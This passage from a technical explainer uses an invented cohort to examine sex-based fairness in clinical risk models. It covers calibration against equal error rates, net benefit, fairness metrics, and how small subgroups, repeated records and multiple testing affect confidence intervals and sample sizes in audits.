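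### Correct risks produce unequal error rates

In the invented cohort, the model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both sexes at the same threshold. If the bell curves describe the scores and the predicted risks are correct in men, that threshold is a risk of 15%. The predicted risks are then too high in women. Among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in both sexes, but the overall odds of the event are 1:24 in women and 1:9 in men, so every woman's actual odds are 9/24 of her predicted odds.

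A woman with a predicted risk of 15% therefore has an actual risk of 6.2%. The predictions for 1,000 women add up to about 73 cases, but 40 occur, which gives an O:E ratio of 0.55. The calibration intercept is ln(9/24) = −0.98 and the calibration slope is 1. The model achieves equal sensitivity and specificity in women and men by predicting risks that are far too high for women.

Suppose the hospital corrects the women's predictions, which lowers them, and keeps the 15% threshold for flagging both women and men. The table compares this policy with the original one, per 1,000 patients.

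| | Men, flagged at 15% | Women, flagged at 15% | Women, same error rates as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at the threshold | 15% | 15% | 6.2% |
| True positives | 80 | 26 | 32 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| False positives | 90 | 39 | 96 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| PPV | 47% | 40% | 25% |

Even when a model's predictions are correct, sensitivity is lower in women. Fewer women than men have a high risk, so a larger share of the cases in women occur in those whose risk is below 15%. A gap in sensitivity alone therefore does not show that the predictions are wrong in either sex.

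### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A dispute over COMPAS led to a formula that explains these results. ProPublica had found a higher false positive rate among Black defendants than White defendants, and the company that made COMPAS replied that PPV was equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when prevalence differs between groups and PPV is equal, the error rates must differ.

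The formula comes from taking the earlier equation for the odds of PPV, where π is the prevalence, and solving it for the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If women and men have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. For women in the invented cohort to have the men's PPV of 47% (8/17) at 80% sensitivity, their false positive rate would have to be (1/24) × (9/8) × 0.80 = 3.75%, instead of 10%. That would require a model that ranks women more accurately, with an AUROC of about 0.97 under the bell-curve assumption. With the existing model, the hospital could reach the same PPV only by raising the women's threshold, which would cut their sensitivity to about 58%.

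Chouldechova also points out that a calibrated score can have different PPVs in different groups. In the table, PPV is 47% in men and 40% in women, even though the predicted risks are correct in both groups and the threshold is the same. PPV is higher in men because it is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, and a larger share of flagged men than of flagged women are far above it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the predicted risks themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

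- The predictions are calibrated within each group.
- Cases have the same average predicted risk in both groups.
- Non-cases have the same average predicted risk in both groups.

A model can be calibrated in both sexes and give women and men the same average predicted risk among cases and among non-cases only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect. Let x be the average predicted risk among cases and y the average among non-cases. In a calibrated group, the average prediction equals the prevalence π, so πx + (1 − π)y = π. For given x and y, only one prevalence solves this equation, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Two groups with different prevalences therefore cannot share the same x and y. In the invented cohort with correct risks, the average prediction among cases is 51% in men and 37% in women, and among non-cases it is 5.5% in men and 2.6% in women.

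Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can be approximately met only when prevalence is nearly equal in the two groups or prediction is nearly perfect. They did not recommend which condition to give up. That choice depends on how being flagged affects patients, which none of these measures includes.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the consequences of a flag into the calculation. Suppose that treating a case brings a benefit B and treating a non-case does harm H. Treating a patient with risk p then gains p × B − (1 − p) × H on average, which is zero when H/B = p / (1 − p). If clinicians choose to treat from a risk of t upwards, they are implicitly saying that one false positive does t / (1 − t) times as much harm as one true positive does good. Counting each true positive as 1 gives

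net benefit = {true positives − [t / (1 − t)] × false positives} / number of patients

A threshold of 15% means accepting up to 5.7 false positives for each true positive. In the invented cohort, flagging women at an actual risk of 15% or more has a net benefit of (26 − 0.176 × 39) / 1,000 = 0.019 per woman. Giving women the same error rates as men has a net benefit of (32 − 0.176 × 96) / 1,000 = 0.015. The difference equals four true positives per 1,000 women. Both policies are better than flagging no women (net benefit 0) or all women (−0.13).

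Equalizing error rates does worse here because it detects six more cases per 1,000 women but produces 57 more false positives, or about nine for each additional case. If the flag leads only to a cheap blood test, clinicians might accept 15 false positives per additional case. Equalizing error rates would then be the better of the two policies for women, but the hospital would also have reason to lower the men's threshold.

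Net benefit is suited to comparing policies within one sex, but not to comparing the sexes, because its maximum is the prevalence of the outcome. At the 15% threshold, it is higher in men (0.064) than in women (0.019), mainly because the outcome is more common in men. Dividing each value by the prevalence in that sex gives 0.64 for men and 0.48 for women, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, identify another problem. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does more damage where the disease is more common. They therefore add back the share of patients who do not have the event:

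subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully prevents the harm). With λ = 0.5, the invented model raises the value from 0.90 to 0.93 in men and from 0.96 to 0.97 in women. The gap shrinks from −0.06 to about −0.04, so by this measure the model reduces inequality between the sexes. This result depends on treating men as the worse-off group because they have more of this one disease, and the smaller gap does not help women whose cases the model misses.

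Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on a model for type 2 diabetes in 477,558 UK Biobank participants, comparing ethnic groups instead of sexes. With nobody treated, the value was 0.938 in Asian participants and 0.980 in White participants. A model that included ethnicity narrowed this difference by 0.0048 (95% confidence interval 0.0032 to 0.0066) and helped both groups. Flagging a random 5% of people also narrowed the difference, by 0.0025, but made both groups worse off, so a smaller difference is not always an improvement.

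### The case for one risk threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that people with the same risk should be treated the same, whatever group they belong to. If the predicted risks are accurate and the benefits and harms of acting are the same for everyone, a single threshold gives the best expected result for each person. In the invented cohort, equal error rates would mean flagging a woman with a risk of 7% but not a man with a risk of 14%. That difference is hard to justify to either of them if treatment would help and harm them equally.

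The researchers object to error rates mainly because these rates average over people far from the threshold, for whom the decision was never in doubt. The averages therefore change with the distribution of risk in each group, even when the hospital applies the same standard to both. This problem, which economists call infra-marginality, explains why sensitivity in the table was 65% in women and 80% in men.

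Equalizing the rates can also hurt both groups. For the Florida data, Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed that the best threshold for detaining a defendant was a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates was then to use 17% for Black defendants and 31% for White defendants, so neither group had the best threshold. In the invented cohort, the hospital could bring men's rates down to the women's by flagging men only at a risk of 32% or higher, but the model would then miss 15 more cases per 1,000 men, and no woman would benefit.

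In an expanded version of the same work, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) reach the stronger conclusion that formal fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning another policy would do better on all the goals under consideration. Similarly, according to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pfohl and colleagues compared several approaches for healthcare models in 2022 and found that adding fairness goals to a model's training typically improved neither its performance nor its net benefit.

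Calibration also matters because clinical guidelines use risk thresholds. The American threshold of 7.5% for considering statins, for example, is meant to reflect the drugs' benefits and side effects. If developers alter a model to equalize its error rates, a displayed risk of 7.5% may correspond to a higher actual risk in one sex and a lower one in the other. Doctors would then unknowingly consider statins at different actual risks in women and men.

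Applying the same risk threshold to women and men can require different score thresholds. CHA2DS2-VASc, a stroke risk score for people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives women an extra point for their sex. In 2014, American guidelines recommended blood thinners for everyone with a score of 2 or more. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* explains that the 2020 guidelines raised the threshold to 3 for women only, which cancels the extra point. Women and men now need the same number of points from other risk factors to reach the threshold for treatment.

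### The case for equal error rates, and the replies

Supporters of equal error rates start from the patients who turn out to have the disease. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when non-cases in one group score higher than non-cases in another, the higher-scoring people have done nothing to warrant their scores. Chouldechova shows how this leads to unequal treatment. If a high score brings a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between people in two groups who have the same outcome is that penalty multiplied by the gap in how often they are flagged. In medicine, a flag usually brings help. With the single 15% threshold, a woman who has the disease is 15 percentage points less likely to get that help than a man who has it.

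The usual reply is that nobody knows who has the disease when the decision is made, so a doctor can give equal treatment to patients with equal predicted risks, but not to those who will turn out to have the disease. This reply is good if the predicted risks use all the relevant information, but weaker if they don't, because calibration is an easy standard to meet.

A model that gave every woman the average female risk of 4% would be perfectly calibrated in women, but at a 15% threshold it would flag none of them and miss every case. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's postcode. The estimates can be calibrated even if the bank refuses loans to creditworthy people in poor areas. A model with good predictors for men and poor ones for women would have a milder form of this problem, and its low sensitivity in women would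 be a useful warning.

However, error rates are an unreliable way to detect poor predictors. In the Florida data, the AUROC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that they could equalize the false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, until their AUROC fell to 0.57. AUROC is a better guide to how informative the predictors are, although it also depends on the mix of patients. In the invented cohort it is 0.93 in both sexes, so the sensitivity gap at 15% is not a sign that the predictors are less informative for women.

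The assumption that benefits and harms are equal for women and men is more open to challenge. If a missed heart attack were more dangerous for women, or a drug had fewer side effects in them, a lower threshold for women would be right. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow both the threshold and λ to differ between groups. Evidence for a different threshold would have to come from studies of the treatment, and there is no reason to expect that threshold to make the error rates equal.

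Limited capacity also weakens the case for a single threshold. If a hospital cannot treat everyone above the best threshold, it has to decide who goes without. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied this with a lung cancer screening model, assuming only 3% of people could be scanned. Varying the threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population changed overall subgroup net benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000 people, but changed subgroup net benefit within that fifth by 4.2. In this example, giving priority to a disadvantaged group therefore reduced overall benefit very little. The researchers did not test whether the same is true for women and men.

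When a model's predicted risks are accurate, the treatment works equally well in both sexes, and the hospital has enough capacity, the stronger argument is for using the same risk threshold for women and men. These conditions are hard to meet, and a hospital can check only some of them from its own data. It should therefore report sensitivity and false positive rates by sex alongside calibration, without assuming that a difference between the sexes in these rates is an error to correct.

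### Sixty-two fairness metrics, one about clinical benefit

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies and found 62 fairness metrics. Of these, 47 compare how well a model performs in different groups, and 15 compare only its outputs, such as the share of each group it flags. Only 18 were designed for healthcare. Just one, the subgroup net benefit of Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, measures whether decisions based on the model help patients.

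The reviewers sorted the metrics into those they recommend, those to use with caution and those they advise against. Their verdicts on the measures most relevant to a comparison by sex were:

| Difference between groups in | Verdict | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended | Report with a calibration measure |
| Average calibration | Caution | Add a calibration curve for each group and a ranking measure |
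| Sensitivity and specificity | Caution | Report both; the result depends on the threshold |
| PPV and negative predictive value | Caution | Report both; the result depends on the threshold |
| Equalized odds as one number | Advised against | Unclear how to combine two error rates |
| Cross-group AUROC | Advised against | Too little testing in healthcare |
| AUPRC | Advised against | Can favour the group with higher prevalence |
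| F1 | Advised against | A wrong model can score higher than a correct one |

Van Calster and Collins co-wrote both papers, so the verdicts on AUPRC and F1 do not independently support Van Calster and colleagues' guidance. The ratings are also qualitative judgements, not results from testing the metrics on data. The reviewers consider subgroup net benefit promising but want more evidence on how it behaves.

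Matos and colleagues also question whether equality is the right goal. A gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may affect patients very differently from an equal gap between 0.70 and 0.60. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, which avoids rewarding a hospital for making the model worse in the group where it works better. They add that a group that benefits less can still have cause for concern, since it may be the first to lose out if performance declines over time.

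### Errors that cancel out within a sex

A model can be calibrated on average in women and in men but wrong for particular kinds of patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to look for such errors without guessing which patients to examine. The method divides patients into "pockets" of people who are similar in the characteristics that predict the outcome.

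To form the pockets, the researchers train a random forest to predict the outcome and treat two patients as similar if many of its trees sort them into the same final group. A second set of pockets, based on a simpler regression, helps find errors linked to one strong predictor. Neither set uses sex or the errors of the model being examined. The researchers then use a separate sample of patients to calculate the average prediction error in each pocket and the difference in that error between women and men. They widen the confidence intervals to allow for testing many pockets at once.

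The second figure helps to separate two explanations for a sex gap in calibration. Women may more often belong to a group of patients for whom the model is wrong regardless of sex, or the model may be wrong by different amounts for women and men who are otherwise alike. Better predictions for that group would help in the first case, while the second calls for a closer look at how the model handles sex.

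In simulations with an error added to one group's predictions, the method located the error better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. The method did less well when the error was unrelated to anything that predicts the outcome. When patients were clustered in 150 units, such as hospitals, the check for errors affecting everyone raised a false alarm in 9.1% of simulations, above the 5% target.

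Modenesi and colleagues applied the method to synthetic data based on the records behind a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. They converted the algorithm's score, which is based on healthcare costs, into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient has. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36. But the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions in a group of sicker patients, who made up a third of the total, and too high by 0.19 to 0.72 in the four healthier groups.

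They also trained two simple models on the same data, one to predict costs and one to predict the number of conditions. With both models' predictions on the same scale, the cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's (interval 0.64 to 0.82), which is more than half the average number of conditions. The difference appeared in every pocket of the main set. The model trained directly on conditions showed no such difference. Presumably, women's care cost more than men's at the same level of recorded illness, so a model trained on costs made women look sicker. Because the data are synthetic, the size of the effect could differ in real patients.

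The other two tests found no sex gaps, but they were less able to detect them. APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, overestimated overall mortality, predicting 11.0% when 8.1% of patients died. In a low-risk pocket with half the patients, it predicted 5.4% when 2.4% died. Two chest X-ray models for fluid around the lungs had no detectable error overall, but their predictions were 23 to 28 percentage points too low in a pocket with 3% of the images. Within the main set of pockets, the researchers could not test for a local sex gap in those holding 53% of the women's images and 41% of the men's.

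A pocket needs at least 100 observations and ten expected cases in each sex to be tested for a sex gap. The tests use a reserved 30% of the data, which in the invented cohort would include about 12 of the 40 female cases, enough to test only one pocket.

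## What small subgroups do to confidence intervals

In the invented cohort, the model identifies 160 of 200 cases in men and 32 of 40 in women. Sensitivity is 80% in both, but the estimate for women is much less certain because it comes from a fifth as many cases. If two of the 32 women had scored just below the threshold instead, sensitivity in women would fall to 75%. The same change for two men would lower sensitivity in men only to 79%.

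### Each measure has its own sample size

The precision of a percentage depends mainly on its denominator, which is the number of cases for sensitivity, non-cases for specificity and flagged patients for PPV. If 40 of the 1,000 women in a hospital's records had the outcome, the hospital can estimate a model's specificity in women from 960 patients but its sensitivity from only 40.

For a share p observed among n patients, the limits of the Wilson confidence interval are

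[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails in small groups. If a model catches ten cases out of ten, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Sutariya and Petersen use Wilson intervals for such ratios in their toolbox, meval.

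| | Men (95% interval) | Women (95% interval) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% (74 to 85) | 80% (65 to 90) | 0 (−14 to +14) |
| Specificity | 90% (89 to 91) | 90% (88 to 92) | 0 (−2 to +2) |
| PPV | 47% (42 to 52) | 25% (18 to 33) | +22 (+13 to +31) |

With 200 male cases and 40 female cases, the 95% margin of error for the sensitivity gap is 1.96 × √(0.16/200 + 0.16/40) = 0.136, or about ±14 percentage points. Although the two sensitivity estimates are identical, the data are compatible with a model that misses 14 more of every 100 cases in women than in men. Five-sixths of the variance comes from the women, so doubling the number of male cases would reduce the margin only from 13.6 to 13.0 points.

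The PPV gap is clearly different from zero even in this small cohort, but it comes entirely from the difference in prevalence between the sexes. A sensitivity gap would mean that the model misses a larger share of cases in one sex, and the cohort is too small to rule out a large gap.

Readers often judge a gap by whether the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. Gaur and colleagues used this rule for lung cancer models, calling a difference in sensitivity or specificity substantial only if the intervals did not overlap. The rule rarely flags a gap that isn't real, but it misses real ones. Suppose the model in the invented cohort had caught 26 of the 40 female cases, or 65%. The women's interval (50% to 78%) would overlap the men's (74% to 85%), but the interval for the 15-point gap would run from about +1 to +31 and exclude zero. When two intervals are equally wide, the gap needed to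 separate them is 1.4 times the gap needed for a significant result in a direct test. An auditor should calculate an interval for the gap itself.

### AUROC with 40 cases

AUROC is a share of pairs, and the women in the cohort form 38,400 of them. These pairs are far from independent, because each of the 40 cases appears in 960. A formula by Hanley and McNeil takes this into account. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ cases and n₀ non-cases,

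variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random cases both outrank one random non-case, which the formula approximates as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random case outranks two random non-cases, which it approximates as 2A²/(1 + A). At an AUROC of 0.93, the standard error is 0.028 in women and 0.013 in men, so the 95% intervals are 0.87 to 0.99 in women and 0.91 to 0.95 in men. An observed gap in AUROC between the sexes would have to exceed about 0.06 to be distinguishable from zero.

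The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, and other assumptions give different margins of error for the same cohort. Birnbaum and Klose's upper bound on the variance of the estimated AUC, A(1 − A) divided by the smaller of n₁ and n₀, holds for any continuous scores.

| Variance calculated from | Standard error in women | Standard error in men | Margin for the gap |
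|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves of equal width | 0.020 | 0.009 | ±0.04 |
| Hanley and McNeil | 0.028 | 0.013 | ±0.06 |
| Birnbaum and Klose's bound | 0.040 | 0.018 | ±0.09 |

Lotfinia and colleagues used simulated studies to compare tests based on the Hanley-McNeil formula with tests based on the bound. When all groups had the same AUROC, tests with the Hanley-McNeil formula falsely detected a difference in up to 31% of studies, compared with at most 9% for the bound. The worst result came from an unusual distribution in which every case scored either above or below all the non-cases. However, the bound missed more real differences. When one group's AUROC was 0.10 lower, the median detection rate was 37% with the bound and 71% with the Hanley-McNeil formula.

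An auditor who has the patients' scores can use DeLong's method to estimate the variance of the AUROC without assuming a distribution for the scores. The method calculates, for each case, the share of non-cases with a lower score and, for each non-case, the share of cases with a higher score. The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of cases, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of non-cases. To compare women with men, the auditor adds the variances for the two sexes and divides the difference between their AUROCs by the square root of the sum. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

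With few cases, DeLong's method estimates the variance from only a few shares. In the earlier example of six women with an AUROC of 0.875, the two cases outrank 100% and 75% of the non-cases. The standard error is 0.18, and the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.22, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. If the lower-scoring case had scored 0.55 instead of 0.35, she would have outranked every non-case. Every share would be 100%, the estimated variance would be zero, and the interval would run from 1 to 1.

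Sutariya and Petersen therefore switch from DeLong's method to Newcombe's if a group has 50 or fewer patients or its AUROC is exactly 1. The cut-off of 50 counts all patients, not just cases, so a group of 1,000 women with five cases would still get a DeLong interval unless its AUROC was exactly 1.

The bootstrap works for more measures, including F1. A computer draws patients at random from the dataset, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the original size, and then recalculates the gap. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the interval. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses 10,000 repetitions to find the interval for a difference in AUROC between two groups. Each sample keeps the original numbers of X-rays with and without the finding, so no sample can end up without cases.

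The bootstrap resamples only the observed cases. If a model detects all ten cases in a group, every bootstrap sample also has a sensitivity of 100%, so the confidence interval has zero width. If a group has only one case, each sample contains either no cases or one or more copies of that patient.

Simulations suggest how large a group must be before standard methods become reliable. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, studied differences in AUROC between two models within the same group of patients, not between women and men. When there was no true difference, the procedure still found a difference in 61% of simulations with groups of 25, compared with the 29% predicted by theory. The simulated and predicted rates were closer in groups of about 200 or more. Confidence intervals for the study's own index, which combines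 the AUROC difference with mortality, contained the true value 91% of the time in groups of ten and about 95% of the time in groups of 100 or more. Larger groups would be needed where the event is rarer.

### One male case, and 13 female ones

In *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline*, Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) fitted sensors to the cars of 51 older drivers to try to detect mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. Nine of the 23 women and one of the 28 men had it.

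The model's AUROC in men was 0.000 because the one man with impairment had a lower score than all 27 other men. With only the driving data, and without age, sex and other personal details, the AUROC in men rose to 0.667 because his score was then higher than those of 18 of the 27. Neither value is strong evidence about men in general. The model missed this man, so sensitivity in men was 0%, with a Wilson interval from 0% to 79%.

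The researchers attribute the result to the model having been trained mainly on women, but their test method may also have contributed. They left out one driver at a time, trained the model on the other 50 and scored the driver they had left out. When they left out the only man with impairment, the training data contained no male cases, which would tend to lower the model's scores for men. The models that scored the other 27 men were trained on data that included him.

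The women's AUROC of 0.429 is also very uncertain. With 9 cases and 14 non-cases, its Hanley-McNeil interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.67, so the model could rank women badly or moderately well.

*Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* (Hwang, Son and colleagues, 2026) had more cases. It followed 96 active people with unstable ankles for two years, during which 28 of 49 men and 13 of 47 women sprained the ankle again. The main model's AUROC was 0.767 in men and 0.775 in women. At a shared threshold, the model flagged 26 of the 28 men who were reinjured and 8 of the 13 women.

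| Ankle model, shared threshold | Men (95% interval) | Women (95% interval) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% (77 to 98) | 62% (36 to 82) | +31 (+5 to +58) |
| False positive rate | 62% (41 to 79) | 24% (12 to 40) | +38 (+12 to +59) |

The false positive rates are calculated from other figures in the paper, and the intervals use Wilson's method. The intervals for both gaps exclude zero. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are both lower in women, which suggests that women's scores are shifted downward. However, the size of the sensitivity gap is very uncertain. A gap of 5 points might not matter to a physiotherapist, but a gap of 58 points would make the model useless for finding women at risk.

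### How many cases an audit needs

To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 cases. At the invented cohort's prevalence of 4%, this requires about 6,150 women.

| Margin for sensitivity in one sex | Cases needed | Women, at 4% prevalence | Men, at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 1,550 | 620 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 6,150 | 2,460 |
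| ±3 points | 683 | 17,075 | 6,830 |

These numbers are minimums. The number of cases among 6,150 women varies by chance, so about half of such studies would have fewer than 246. The gap between women and men is also less certain than the value for either sex. With 246 cases in each sex, the margin for the gap is ±7 points. Reducing it to ±5 would take 492 cases in each sex, which would require about 12,300 women.

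Another way to plan a study is by its power, the chance that it will detect a gap of a given size. If the true sensitivity in the invented cohort were 80% in men and 65% in women, a statistical test would detect the difference about half the time. The true gap would have to be a little over 20 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. To detect a 5-point gap with that power, a study would need about 1,090 cases in each sex, which would mean enrolling about 27,000 women.

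Few audits come close to such numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on subgroup audits of clinical risk models, uses simulations to estimate the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 in error rates. The chance is 15% with 1,000 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. In the paper's benchmark, the median group has 308 patients and none has as many as 8,000.

The same table gives 0.046 as the smallest detectable gap for 1,000 patients, which seems to contradict the 15% chance of detecting a larger gap. Presumably the sample size in the simulation includes all the patients in a group, while the sample size in the formula for the smallest detectable gap includes only those in the denominator of the error rate. A reader who confused the two would greatly overestimate the audit's power.

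A sample large enough to estimate AUROC precisely can be too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. *powerROC* (2025) describes a web tool that calculates sample size from the expected AUROC, the prevalence and the desired width of the confidence interval, and recommends a width of 0.1 or less. With an AUROC of 0.93 and a prevalence of 4%, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a sample of about 1,210 women, including 49 cases, for a width of 0.1. With 49 cases, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 80% would be ±11 percentage points.

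### A study planned for overall sensitivity

Studies of medical devices often enroll enough patients to answer a question about everyone together, without planning how precise the estimates for each sex will be. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software from Anumana for detecting a low ejection fraction from a standard ECG. To succeed, the study needed lower confidence limits above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity.

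The researchers expected a sensitivity of at least 85% and calculated that 617 cases (patients with a low ejection fraction) would give them 90% power. They would need 6,170 patients if 10% were cases and 12,340 if 5% were. They extracted 16,000 records because they did not know the prevalence or how many ECGs would be unusable. The final 13,960 patients included 1,096 cases, and sensitivity was 84.5% (82.2% to 86.6%).

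This calculation did not consider women and men separately. The study had nearly twice as many cases as planned. If a third of them were women, as in the Eko stethoscope study, about 365 cases were female and the margin for women would be ±4 points, which is good precision. With the planned 617 cases, about 206 of them women, the margin would have been ±5 points. A sensitivity of 84.5% in women would then have had a lower limit of about 79%, below the standard the study set for the whole group.

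The main text compares the sexes only with a Breslow-Day test, which found no significant difference. The figures for each sex are in the supplement. The test compares odds ratios, which combine sensitivity and specificity into one number, so it can easily miss a shift in scores. In the invented cohort, lowering women's scores by half a standard deviation cuts their sensitivity from 80% to 63%, but it also raises their specificity enough that their odds ratio would be about 44, compared with 36 in men. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the software misses the same share of cases in women and men.

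### Showing that a gap is small

An auditor needs an equivalence test to show that the gap between women and men is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. This test usually combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. It gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

In the invented cohort, the observed sensitivity gap is exactly zero, but its 90% interval is −11 to +11 points, so the cohort cannot establish equivalence within 10 points. For the AUROC gap, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a 90% interval of −0.051 to +0.051, which is just too wide to establish equivalence within 0.05.

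If true sensitivity is 80% in both sexes, a study needs about 274 cases in each sex for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 1,100 cases in each, which requires more than 27,000 women. Most single hospitals can therefore detect a very large gap or rule one out, but they cannot show that sensitivity is nearly equal.

### Several records from one patient

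All these calculations assume that each record comes from a different patient. If 40 women with the event had three X-rays each, the 120 positive images would provide less information than single images from 120 women.

To measure how much this matters for chest X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues randomly shuffled patients' recorded race, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. They then tested for differences in two ways. A sound test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time.

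| Share of tests with P < 0.05 when groups differ only by chance | Counting images | Resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 13% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 52% | 5% |

When the researchers treated each image as independent, more than half the tests for false positive rate found a difference that did not exist. Chance alone typically produced a gap 2.1 times as large as the image count implied. For this measure, the images therefore gave less precision than a quarter as many independent images would have. The researchers shuffled race, but the same problem affects comparisons by sex because all of a patient's images belong to the same sex.

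Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that detects an enlarged heart. Its sensitivity was 48% (±2 points) on 13,134 X-rays of male patients and 46% (±3) on 9,127 of female patients. The male-minus-female gap of 2 points has an interval of roughly −2 to +6. These intervals are about as wide as they would be if every X-ray were counted as a separate patient. Lotfinia and colleagues found that repeated images increased chance differences in sensitivity by a factor of about 1.4. Applying that factor here would widen the interval for the gap to about −3 to +7.

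Repeated records can inflate estimated performance as well as precision. Moshfeghi and colleagues had 20,145 car trips from their 51 drivers. An earlier version of their analysis, which treated trips as independent and let information leak from the training data into the test data, gave an AUROC of 0.972. When they corrected both errors, the AUROC fell to 0.698, with an interval from 0.493 to 0.872.

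### Gaps that cannot be negative

Many audits report the difference between the highest and lowest group values, or the absolute difference between two groups. This gap is almost always above zero, even when the model works equally well for everyone. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that these measures overstate the true differences on average, and that the error is greatest when some groups are small.

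In the invented cohort, if the true sensitivity is 80% in both sexes, the absolute gap between the observed sensitivities would average 5.5 points over repeated studies. With ten groups of 40 cases each, all with a true sensitivity of 80%, the highest observed sensitivity would exceed the lowest by about 19 points on average. A signed gap between two groups with equal true sensitivity would average zero, because positive and negative errors cancel out over repeated studies.

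For more than two groups, Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance between groups, because its upward bias has a simple form:

expected variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance of the group estimates

An analyst can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from a measure of how much groups differ. An ordinary bootstrap still gives misleading confidence intervals, because resampling adds sampling variance a second time. A "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both amounts. On a widely used income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the differences were not significant after the correction.

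In the ankle study, Hwang and colleagues summarised their results with an equalized-odds gap, the larger of the absolute gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. It was 0.384 (0.210 to 0.670) with a shared threshold and 0.164 (0.044 to 0.431) with a separate threshold for each sex. The second interval excludes zero, but it would almost certainly do so even if there were no true gap. With so few patients, a model with equal error rates in both sexes would have an average equalized-odds gap of about 0.15, so 0.164 is about what chance alone would produce.

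Lotfinia and colleagues applied similar reasoning to nine published imaging studies, comparing each reported difference with what chance would produce in groups of that size. Of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were significant. Of 34 differences in AUROC, one was significant using the Hanley-McNeil variance and none using the upper bound.

The only significant AUROC difference was a gap of 0.014 between women and men, in a chest X-ray model tested on more than 17,000 images per sex. A gap of 0.150 between skin tones in a skin cancer model was not significant, because the smaller group had only 207 images. Statistical significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the gap, so it is a poor guide to which gap matters more.

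### Testing many gaps at once

An audit that compares women and men on three measures for each of 13 findings runs 39 tests. If there were no true gaps, about two of the tests would still have a P value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, which Bissoto and colleagues used, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so a P value here would have to be below 0.0013 to count as significant. The margin for the sensitivity gap in the invented cohort would grow from ±14 to ±22 points.

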